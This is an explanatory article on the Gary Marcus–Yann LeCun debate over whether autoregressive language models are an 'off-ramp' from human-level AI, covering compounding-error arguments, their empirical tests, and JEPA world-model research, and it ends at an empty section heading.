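# Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun on whether autoregressive language models are an "off-ramp" from human-level AI

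## What LeCun and Marcus were arguing about

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. In February 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that such models were an "off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI, an exit that leads somewhere else. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised the same technology for years, agreed, but complained that LeCun was repeating him without credit and had picked the wrong alternative to LLMs.

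LeCun made his name in computer vision, where he helped develop convolutional neural networks, which much of modern image recognition uses. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is now executive chairman of a start-up, AMI Labs, and still holds a chair at New York University (NYU), according to the biographical note in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026).

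Marcus came to AI from studying how people learn. In *open letter responding to yann lecun*, he recalls experiments he ran with infants in 1999, from which he argued that humans learn faster than the machines of the day. He argued in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that any account of thinking should include explicit rules and variables. He and the NYU computer scientist Ernest Davis complained in *Rebooting AI* (2019) that machine learning was not learning about the world. Marcus was also a professor at NYU until he retired early. Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, introduces him as one of the best-known sceptics of generative AI, which produces text, images and video.

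### How an autoregressive model writes

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose it receives the unfinished sentence "The glass fell off the table and". The network turns these tokens into numbers, passes them through its layers, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For illustration, the probabilities might be 0.40 for "shattered", 0.35 for "broke", 0.05 for "rolled" and almost nothing for "sang". The program then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "shattered", it adds that word to the sentence and feeds the longer text back into the network to get probabilities for the next token. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the text.

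The procedure is autoregressive because each output becomes part of the next input. LeCun went through the same steps in a long interview in early 2024, which Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* reproduces. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of n tokens is a product with one factor per token:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so the last factor is the probability of the final token given all the tokens before it. LeCun's best-known technical objection to this token-by-token procedure is that small risks of a wrong token accumulate over a long answer.

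Training uses the same set-up. The training program takes an existing passage, hides what comes next, and adjusts the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. Researchers call this self-supervised learning, because the text supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. Predicting the next token is one version of it, and another is filling in gaps in the middle of a passage using the words on both sides.

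Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computation without changing its basic design. LeCun told Fridman that the field was surprised, around the time OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, by how much better autoregressive language models got at language as they got bigger. The "off-ramp" argument was about whether continuing to scale them can lead to human-level AI.

### The thread of February 2023

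The phrase comes from a Twitter thread that LeCun (2023) posted on 4 February, whose opening post reads in full, "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp". In the rest of the thread, of which there is a copy on the link-sharing site Upcarta, he narrowed the claim to LLMs that "auto-regressively & reactively predict the next word", which he said "can neither plan nor reason". He called transformers, the type of neural network inside nearly every LLM, "clearly a component of the solution" if they were pretrained by self-supervised learning and sat within a larger system that could reason, plan and learn how reality works. He linked to his own design for such a system and granted that LLMs in their current form were useful and fun.

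The clarification changes the claim considerably, because LeCun objects to producing answers one token after another without a plan, not to the trained network itself. In the Fridman interview he sketched an alternative. A future system would first work out its answer as a representation, a list of numbers that stands for the answer's content and doesn't depend on any language. It would then improve that representation step by step, using a score for how well it answers the question. LeCun would keep next-token generation only for the last stage, where an autoregressive decoder, possibly a very simple one, would put the result into words.

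This leaves the off-ramp claim somewhat ambiguous. If someone adds a planner or a search procedure to a pretrained transformer and the combined system does well, LeCun can count it as the larger system he asked for, and his opponents can count it as an LLM.

LeCun put the point more harshly fourteen months later, at an event at Meta's London office on 9 April 2024. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024), he said that on the path towards human-level intelligence an LLM was "basically an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end". Some quotation sites credit the line to the Fridman podcast, but the transcript does not contain it. On the podcast, LeCun said more mildly that autoregressive LLMs were useful and could support a whole ecosystem of applications, but were "missing essential components".

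Both times, LeCun listed the same four missing abilities: reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world. In London he no longer distinguished next-word prediction from pretrained transformers, at least in the part that people quote. But he also said that evening that these systems could never reach human level "unless you change the architecture", which is close to his original qualification.

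### What Marcus objected to

Marcus did not object to the verdict, and his first complaint was about credit. Months before the thread appeared, *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?* (Marcus, 2022) had listed LeCun's recent statements alongside older ones by Marcus. His open letter later added the word "off-ramp" to the list, which he wrote that LeCun took up "only after ChatGPT appeared".

Marcus's second complaint was about LeCun's proposed replacement for the LLM, which is still deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. In 2018 Marcus had written that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" if it was to lead to general intelligence. LeCun's alternative trains on video and other sensory data instead of text, and it predicts something other than words, but Marcus's 2018 objection applies to it as much as to ChatGPT. If that objection is right, LeCun's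 alternative is also an off-ramp from human-level AI.

### What they share and where they part

LeCun and Marcus agree on a lot. Both say that LLMs are useful, and neither thinks that scaling them is enough to reach human-level AI. LeCun told Fridman that scale was "necessary but not sufficient", and Marcus, in *the false glorification of yann lecun*, quotes him saying in spring 2025 that there was "absolutely no way" to get there just by scaling LLMs. Marcus argued in 2022 that the measures that improved with scale did not capture genuine comprehension, and that the so-called scaling laws were observations that might stop holding.

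And both say that the missing piece is a world model: an internal model of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict the results of actions. LeCun's definition is nearly a formula. Given the state of the world at time t and an action the system might take, the model predicts the state at the next moment:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ)

where s is the state, a the action and f whatever the system has learned. With such a function a machine can plan. It tries out sequences of actions inside the model, looks at where each one ends up, and picks the sequence whose end comes closest to the goal. In London LeCun used the example of a chair that somebody pushes to the left or to the right of a room. A system that can predict both outcomes can choose between them.

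For years Marcus used the term "cognitive model" for much the same thing, though he and LeCun differ on what the model consists of. Marcus quotes his own advice from February 2020 that the field should work on "deriving, updating, and reasoning over cognitive models" instead of ever larger word predictors.

In the chair example, a system of LeCun's kind would represent the state of the room as a long list of numbers, which the network has learned to compute from video. Pushing the chair changes the numbers. Nobody assigns one of them to the chair's position, because the network only has to predict the next list well enough to plan with. LeCun's main design for learning this way is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts the representation of missing or future input and ignores unpredictable detail such as leaves moving in the wind.

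Marcus wants a representation that a programmer could read. His representation of the room would hold a record for this particular chair, a separate record for chairs in general, and a rule such as "if someone pushes x to y, then x is at y". The letters x and y are variables, so the rule works for any object and any place, including ones absent from training. This is symbol manipulation, which means computing with explicit variables, rules and structured facts, as logic, algebra and ordinary computer programs do. Marcus favours combining it with neural networks, an approach called neurosymbolic AI.

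LeCun prefers lists of numbers partly for a practical reason. If small changes in a representation cause small changes in its score, a program can calculate how to adjust the numbers to improve the answer step by step. It can't do this with discrete symbols, so it has to generate many candidates and keep the best. LeCun called this "incredibly wasteful" when describing LLMs that do it with strings of tokens. Marcus wants symbols for reliability, because a rule over variables applies the same way each time. He has complained since GPT-2 that LLMs reason unreliably and make things up.

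LeCun and Marcus disagree less than the tone of their exchanges suggests. In 2022, LeCun and Jacob Browning wrote that everyone in deep learning agrees that "symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature" of human-like AI. Marcus quotes this with some indignation, since LeCun had spent part of his career arguing against symbols. Marcus has also pointed out that LeCun's design has separate modules for perception, memory and action that engineers specify before any learning starts, which he counts as a concession on innate structure. On this reading, neither man denies that a human-level system must handle symbols or start with some structure. They disagree about how much of this engineers have to build in explicitly and how much a network can learn.

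### From the NYU debate to AMI Labs

- **2017.** LeCun and Marcus debated at NYU, with the philosopher David Chalmers as moderator. Marcus, in *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, remembers a civil evening, which he opened with a list of points of agreement that LeCun had approved the same day. By Marcus's account, LeCun argued that AI systems needed no innate structure.
- **2 January 2018.** Marcus posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. LeCun called it "mostly wrong", and the friendship ended there.
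- **Autumn 2019.** Marcus published examples of GPT-2 failing to keep track of how events unfold. LeCun replied that he was fighting a rear-guard battle.
- **Summer 2022.** LeCun published his design for a machine that plans with a learned world model. Marcus's essay on how new it was followed.
- **4 February 2023.** LeCun posted the off-ramp thread.
- **9 April 2024.** LeCun added "a distraction, a dead end" in London.
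- **November 2025.** The *Financial Times* reported that LeCun was leaving Meta after twelve years to start his own company. Olson (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg Picks Groupthink Over AI Godfather*, read the departure as a sign that Meta had given up looking for the next idea in order to copy ChatGPT.
- **12 October 2026.** LeCun said in Seoul that the next breakthrough would come from world models, and not from LLMs.

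The new company, AMI Labs, takes its name from "advanced machine intelligence", LeCun's preferred term for the goal, and "ami" is also French for "friend". Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that the company had announced more than $1 billion in funding by the time he lectured there on 1 April 2026. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) gives the sum as $1.03 billion. That is a lot for a dissenting view, but little next to the hundreds of billions that LeCun told the Brown audience others had invested in the expectation that LLMs would reach human level. He called that expectation "complete BS". His own timetable was that, within five years at the very best, people might be convinced that they were on a good path.

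By October LeCun had narrowed his complaint to the physical world. In 2024 he had listed reasoning among the things that current systems could not do. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), relaying *The Korea Herald*, reports that he conceded in Seoul that LLMs do very well at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But he said that no robot can do a job without training for it and no car drives itself everywhere without human help, while a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

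Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that Marcus, speaking at a conference the previous December, called LLMs useful but doubted that they would ever deliver the revolution their developers promised. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with the full range of human abilities, still might. (LeCun dislikes the term because he thinks human intelligence is far from general.) Marcus said the problem with LLMs is that "you can't really align them", meaning that nobody can reliably make them do what people want.

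## LeCun's case against autoregressive models, and how it has held up

LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive LLMs is a calculation about long answers. He presented it at an NYU debate in March 2023, on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and was still using it at a seminar there in September 2025. His other arguments are based on how little data text contains, how people plan, and the fixed amount of computation a model uses to produce each token.

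### The compounding-error argument

Most questions have many correct answers, because there are many ways to word one, but among all possible strings of tokens the correct ones are rare. Each time the model picks a token, there is some probability e that the pick takes the answer outside the correct set. Suppose that e is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that an answer which has gone wrong stays wrong. Then an answer of n tokens is correct only if the model gets through all n steps without a bad pick:

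P(correct) = (1 − e) × (1 − e) × … × (1 − e) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.001, or one bad pick in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens, several pages of text, less than 1% of the time. A better model has a smaller e, which delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The marketing trade site PPC Land, reporting on the September 2025 slides, quotes LeCun's conclusion that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He also argued that these models therefore "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc."

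### Data, planning and computation per token

The same slides put a four-year-old's visual input at 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes and an LLM's training text at 0.9 × 10¹⁴. LeCun explained the sums again in an interview covered by IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). An LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. A child of four has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second:

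16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A person would need about 400,000 years to read a language model's training text, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026). LeCun concludes that nobody will ever reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

This comparison covers only raw volume. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, so most of those bytes are repetition. LeCun grants that but says video still contains a lot of information about how the world works. People born blind reach human intelligence without any of this visual data, although they also learn about physical objects through touch and hearing. The argument is also about learning from text, not about generating one token at a time. Developers already turn images into tokens and mix them with text, and LeCun needs a different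 argument, about unpredictable detail in video, to rule out that approach.

LeCun's planning example is a trip from NYU to Paris. The traveller first chooses a means of transport and a route, then breaks each stage into smaller steps, down to avoiding obstacles on the pavement. An LLM can write the upper levels of such a plan because plenty of people have described how to get to an airport. But hardly anyone has described in words how to get up from a chair, and LeCun thinks planning at that level requires a world model.

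LeCun's argument from computation starts from the network's fixed number of layers. He told Fridman that an LLM therefore does about the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. It can do more computation on a hard question only by producing more tokens.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for the sum of several of the numbers. When the models had to answer immediately, even very large ones could not reliably add more than six numbers, and DeepSeek-V3 failed at four. DeepSeek-R1, a version of the same model that writes out its reasoning first, could add more than 100. So LeCun is right about the limit, but a model can get round it by writing out its reasoning one token at a time.

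### What correction does to the formula

LeCun's slide states the assumption that errors are independent. His formula also assumes, less obviously, that the model never corrects itself, and critics challenged this early. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in 2023 that models do revise their mistakes when they reason in writing. A model may write down a wrong intermediate result and replace it some lines later. The probability of a correct final answer can then rise as the text gets longer, which is impossible under the formula.

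Suppose a model catches and repairs 99% of its errors. The effective error rate drops from 0.001 to 0.00001, with these results:

| Length of answer | Correct, without repair | Correct, with 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% | 99% |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.7% | 95% |
| 100,000 tokens | practically never | 37% |

The last row shows the part of LeCun's argument that still holds. If some errors go uncorrected at a constant rate, the chance of a correct answer still declines with length, but an answer must be a hundred times longer for it to fall as far. Whether that matters depends on how long the answers have to be.

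Sinha and colleagues even use the formula to argue for more scaling. If p is the accuracy of a single step, a model completes a task of length H with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance on a task of about 693 steps. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which looks like almost no progress on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

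A stronger defence of LeCun drops the assumption of a constant error rate. In ordinary training, a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own. One odd token puts it in a situation slightly unlike anything in its training, where it is more likely to make another error, which takes it even further from what it was trained on. Researchers call this exposure bias. The problem resembles that of a learner who has only watched good drivers and has never seen anyone steer back from the edge of the road. If this happens, the chance that a long answer stays correct should fall even faster than (1 − e)ⁿ. The defence is weakest where the training text contains many mistakes followed by corrections.

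*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) restates the worry that the model cannot roll back an early error, which may then spread through the rest of its reasoning. A token does stay in the text once the program has picked it, but later tokens can correct it, so the question is how much harm the mistake does by staying there.

Sinha and colleagues tested this directly. They gave each model the plan and all the facts it needed, so it only had to look up one word and update a running total each turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even Qwen3-32B, the best openly available model in this part of the study, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then rewrote the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.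 Larger models handled long, error-free histories better, but they remained sensitive to earlier errors.

The drift that LeCun's defenders describe is real in models that answer directly, but letting the model think first removed it on this simple task. Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when none was. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right result, may weaken its tendency to continue whatever pattern it sees. Another possible reason they give is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn afresh.

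### How accuracy falls with length

If (1 − e)ⁿ were right, accuracy would decline steadily from the first token, but two groups have measured the curve and both found a different shape.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repetitive tasks with one right answer. The models had to shift every letter in a string by one place, add long whole numbers, or multiply strings of operators from quantum mechanics, without tools such as a code interpreter. The researchers plotted 19 curves of accuracy against task length, and on every one they could reject the hypothesis that errors are independent. Accuracy stayed close to perfect and then dropped sharply, at lengths between 7 and 344 steps. In the formula they use to describe this, the error rate per step grows by between 0.3%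 and 10% with every step added to the task, though other formulas with a similar drop fit about as well. Once the drop begins, accuracy falls faster than in LeCun's argument, which assumes a constant error rate per step.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, ran eight such tasks on three reasoning models, using about 200,000 prompts. They report that the independent-error formula "does not fit the empirical data well". They explain the errors as small inaccuracies that build up in attention, the part of a transformer that weighs the earlier tokens, until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. They too found that accuracy stays near 100% before falling. But in their formula the fall eventually becomes slower than exponential, whereas Hou and colleagues found one faster than exponential, so it is still unclear how inaccurate very long outputs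 become. Their formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt told the model which method to use.

These are artificial tasks, and as Raju and Netrapalli point out, an LLM could easily write a program to do them. But their study shows that the collapse need not be a failure of reasoning, because accuracy collapsed even in some tasks where the prompt spelled out the whole procedure. They also suggest that writing in tokens has an advantage, because choosing a token discards the small inaccuracies in the model's internal numbers, much as rounding does. This is awkward for LeCun's proposal that a system should work out its answer in continuous numbers and turn it into words only at the end.

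Arbuzov and colleagues attack the formula from another side. They cite earlier work in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended on distant context, and argue that success hinges on these key tokens, because the rest are easy to predict. With k key tokens in an answer of n tokens, they write

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. This helps less than it seems to. Five expected errors in an answer do about the same damage whether they are spread over 5,000 tokens or packed into 450. The decay is gentler than exponential only if k grows more slowly than n, and a stable share of 9% would mean that k grows in step with n. The authors present slower growth as a hypothesis, and they have not measured k and the two error rates together on any one benchmark.

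*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) offers the best theoretical support for LeCun. It proves that if every step carries at least some minimum risk of a fatal error, not counting harmless changes of wording, the chance of an acceptable output decays exponentially with length. The proof assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier mistake, which critics reject. More usefully, Majumdar works out where the decay should be mild. In a computer program, most tokens depend mainly on their neighbours, so an error stays local and a checker can find it early, whereas in a poem everything depends on everything else, and no checker can judge the first half before the second is written.

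### Reasoning models and longer tasks

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out a long chain of working before they answer, and their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to reach correct results this way. They still produce one token at a time, so the off-ramp claim covers them. If the compounding-error argument held, it would apply most strongly to these models, because they write the most. LeCun's 2023 thread was about models that predict the next word "reactively", and one could argue that a model that checks its own working no longer does that, but that would mean the fault was never in writing token by token.

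In the adding task, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest sum each reasoning model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four models are from 2025.

METR, a non-profit, tests AI systems on more realistic work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. METR (2026) says that it has only about 230 tasks, and that other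 reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. The rise in horizons is still far too large for either problem to explain.

A METR finding about GPT-5 counts more directly against LeCun's formula. If failures came from random errors accumulating, a model should have similar odds of success on all tasks of similar length. But on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. That looks much more like a model that can do some tasks and not others.

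The results of 2026 go well beyond these tests. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The compounding-error argument implies that autoregressive models have almost no hope of producing a long proof, since one wrong step can ruin it. Even if LeCun credited a surrounding search program for such a proof, an autoregressive model would still be a working part of a machine that reasons, which is hard to reconcile with calling these models an off-ramp.

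Results on paid work are more mixed. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often an AI agent does a real freelance project at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. But in November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its staff on any task.

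### LeCun's defence in late 2026

At the Seoul event in October, LeCun said that AI can already prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots struggle with household chores that many ten-year-olds can do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制*, 2026). He attributes this to sequences of symbols being much easier to predict than most of what happens in the real world. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) summarizes him as saying that LLMs do not reliably understand physical laws or the consequences of actions.

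This is narrower than LeCun's claim in his 2023 thread that LLMs "can neither plan nor reason", which made no exception for symbols. Proving a theorem is reasoning, and a programming task that takes a person many hours needs at least some planning, so the 2023 claim no longer holds as a general statement about LLMs. LeCun has also softened his position on control. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. A year earlier, he had called these models "not controllable" in his slides.

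His explanation for the exceptions is also doubtful. Nobody could have predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by continuing familiar text. Mathematics and code may be exceptions because a computer can check the result, which helps both in training and in catching errors along the way, as Majumdar's analysis would suggest. If LeCun were right that symbols are what matters, LLMs should also do well on symbolic tasks that have no automatic check, such as writing a good research report. Epoch AI's tasks are largely of this kind, and the models fell short. METR likewise found that AI agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

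LeCun has also responded, as 박 reports, that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people already have. This argument fits Epoch AI's results better, but it doesn't explain why generating text token by token would make a model unoriginal.

LeCun's case is strongest on the physical world. According to 凤凰网, he argued in Seoul that having capable chatbots but no comparable robots shows how far understanding language is from understanding reality. LLMs have improved enormously since 2023, but the robots and fast-learning cars he asks for still don't exist. This supports his view that scaling LLMs is not enough. It is weaker evidence for his own approach, because nobody has built such a robot with a learned world model either.

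## JEPA or explicit symbols: what each man would build instead

Researchers have built small versions of LeCun's replacement for the LLM and tried them on robots and on simple physics. Marcus has mostly described what a world model should contain without building one, so the evidence for his approach comes from other people's systems.

### How JEPA learns

A JEPA has two encoders and a predictor. One encoder turns what the system observes into a representation, and the other does the same for what is missing, such as a hidden patch of a video or the next few frames. The predictor estimates the second representation from the first, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the error.

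Meta's V-JEPA 2 works this way on video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and minimising

‖P(m, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts missing, y is the full clip, E and Ē are the two encoders, P is the predictor, and m gives the predictor the locations of the gaps. The double bars stand for the total difference between the two lists of numbers. A model that generates video also has to get the pixels right. LeCun called pixel prediction a false problem in a talk that 雷峰网 covered in September 2026 in *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

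The formula has a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If both encoders output the same list for every clip, say all zeros, the predictor can output zeros too, and the error is zero although the network has learned nothing. In V-JEPA 2, the second encoder's parameters are a slow-moving average of the first's, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error. This works in practice, but the trivial solution would still score perfectly. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) describes a newer version, LeJEPA, as an attempt to replace such engineering tricks. LeJEPA adds a penalty unless the representations of different inputs spread out like a bell curve in every direction. A constant output has no spread, so it no longer scores well.

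### How it plans

For planning, the predictor also needs the machine's next actions as input. Assran and colleagues froze V-JEPA 2's encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video and a record of the arm's movements. The resulting model, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes a picture of the goal and searches for actions that should lead to it.

Suppose the representation had only two numbers, the positions of the gripper and of a cup in centimetres. The camera shows (10, 40), and the goal picture, with the gripper at the cup, gives (40, 40). The arm can move at most 13 cm at a time. The program runs candidate plans through the predictor:

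| Plan | Predicted result | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| Right 10, right 10, right 10 | (40, 40) | 0 |
| Right 13, right 13, right 13 | (49, 40) | 9 |
| Left 5, right 10, right 10 | (25, 40) | 15 |

It keeps the best plans, generates new ones close to them, and repeats this several times. The arm then makes only the first move of the best plan, the camera takes another picture, and the search starts again. The real system represents each picture with about 360,000 numbers.

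This is the planning LeCun asks for, but V-JEPA 2-AC does it by generating hundreds of candidate plans and keeping the best, which he called wasteful in LLMs. Assran and colleagues mention calculating how to improve a plan as a possible alternative. They also report that errors accumulate when the model feeds its own predictions back in to look further ahead, a problem LeCun also sees in autoregressive text.

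### Results on robots

Assran and colleagues tried the system on robot arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate over a million recorded robot movements. Each figure averages ten trials in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
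| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, they also tested a planner built on Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

These are good results for 62 hours of robot video. But the researchers had to try several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. For pick-and-place, they also supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the gripped object and one of it near its destination. So people chose the stages that LeCun's traveller to Paris has to work out alone.

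### Tests of intuitive physics

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and timing how long they look. Researchers can test a video model in a similar way by playing it a possible and an impossible clip and treating its prediction error as surprise. The model passes if its error is higher for the impossible clip, so guessing would score 50%.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, including LeCun, gave V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, three such tests in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). It scored 98%, 66% and 62%, while a model that predicts pixels and two multimodal LLMs stayed near chance. They conclude that a system can learn intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects, as LeCun argues against Marcus. But V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks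 on collisions or on solidity, the principle that objects cannot pass through each other.

Scores fell on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a harder test with more realistic scenes. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5%, compared with 96.4% for people. The best LLM tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.6%, so JEPA's advantage had almost disappeared. The models' scores are also inflated, because the researchers ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

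Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found one reason for the failures. They hid a moving ball and checked whether V-JEPA 2's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a scene with the ball still there or to one without it. The 600-million-parameter version's prediction was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases at first, but in none about 0.3 seconds later. Five-month-old infants expect hidden objects to persist. When the researchers also hid 90% of the rest of the picture, as in V-JEPA 2's original training, this version kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds, but the smaller and larger versions still stopped within 0.3 seconds. A version of Cosmos that predicts video one token at a time kept predicting a stationary hidden ball for over two seconds, so predicting representations gave no clear advantage here.

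The encoder's output still indicated whether a ball was present, and the failure was in the predictor. Another 3,000 training steps on artificial scenes with boxes raised the share of scenes in which the predictor kept a boxed ball in its predictions from 5% to 100%. So a JEPA can learn that hidden objects persist, as LeCun would expect, although this one had not reliably learned it from a million hours of ordinary video.

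The test itself also has a problem. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. V-JEPA 2's prediction error was higher on average when the sphere stopped, even on the platform, where stopping is the only possible outcome. Its "surprise" depended on how the sphere moved, not on whether that movement was physically possible. This makes both high and low scores on the earlier tests harder to interpret.

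Robots may not need to pass such tests. *RoboJEPA* (2026) compares V-JEPA 2 with its successor, V-JEPA 2.1, which scores lower on IntPhys 2 but estimates depth with about half the error. Hristov and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of spatial detail matters more for robot control than physical understanding does. They also found that three models that take actions as input made larger errors when given the wrong action, a minimum requirement for planning. Two of these models were built to plan in the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC.

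### The small text model that beat larger LLMs

In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, published in October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun trained a text JEPA with 109 million parameters and compared it with LLMs of up to 72 billion. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, quotes an AI influencer who greeted the study with "Yann LeCun was right".

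The study uses 1,024 captioned images to measure whether a text model and an image model represent the same things as similar. For each image, the researchers list the ten other images that the image model represents most similarly. They then do the same for its caption with the text model and count how many of the ten match.

| Text model | Parameters | Matching neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA, different descriptions of one image | 109 million | 18.4% |
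| Next-token prediction, same texts | 109 million | 11.1% |
| JEPA, two masked copies of one text | 109 million | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 70 billion | 15.1% |

The second row is the fairest comparison because the models are the same size and use the same texts, and the JEPA clearly wins. But the third row shows that the JEPA design alone doesn't explain the win. The JEPA benefited from information about which descriptions belong to the same image. In a smaller experiment, next-token prediction gained almost nothing from paired captions, so the advantage seems to require both the design and the pairs.

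The pairs also bring in visual information. An image-captioning program wrote two of the three descriptions of each image, so the JEPA was trained on text derived from the images, though not on the images themselves. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced those captions with a paraphrase made from text alone, the score in a smaller run dropped from 10.7% to 6.0%.

The 18.4% figure is also low, at fewer than two neighbours in ten. The study did not test the model on reasoning, planning or answering questions, and its theory leaves out JEPAs that predict the results of actions, the kind LeCun proposes as world models. It therefore supports a narrower claim, that next-token prediction is an inefficient way to make text representations agree with visual ones. The study also argues that next-token prediction is itself a kind of JEPA with badly chosen pairs, each made up of the beginning of a text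 and its continuation. On that view, the two approaches look closer than LeCun's term "off-ramp" suggests.

### What Marcus wants in a world model

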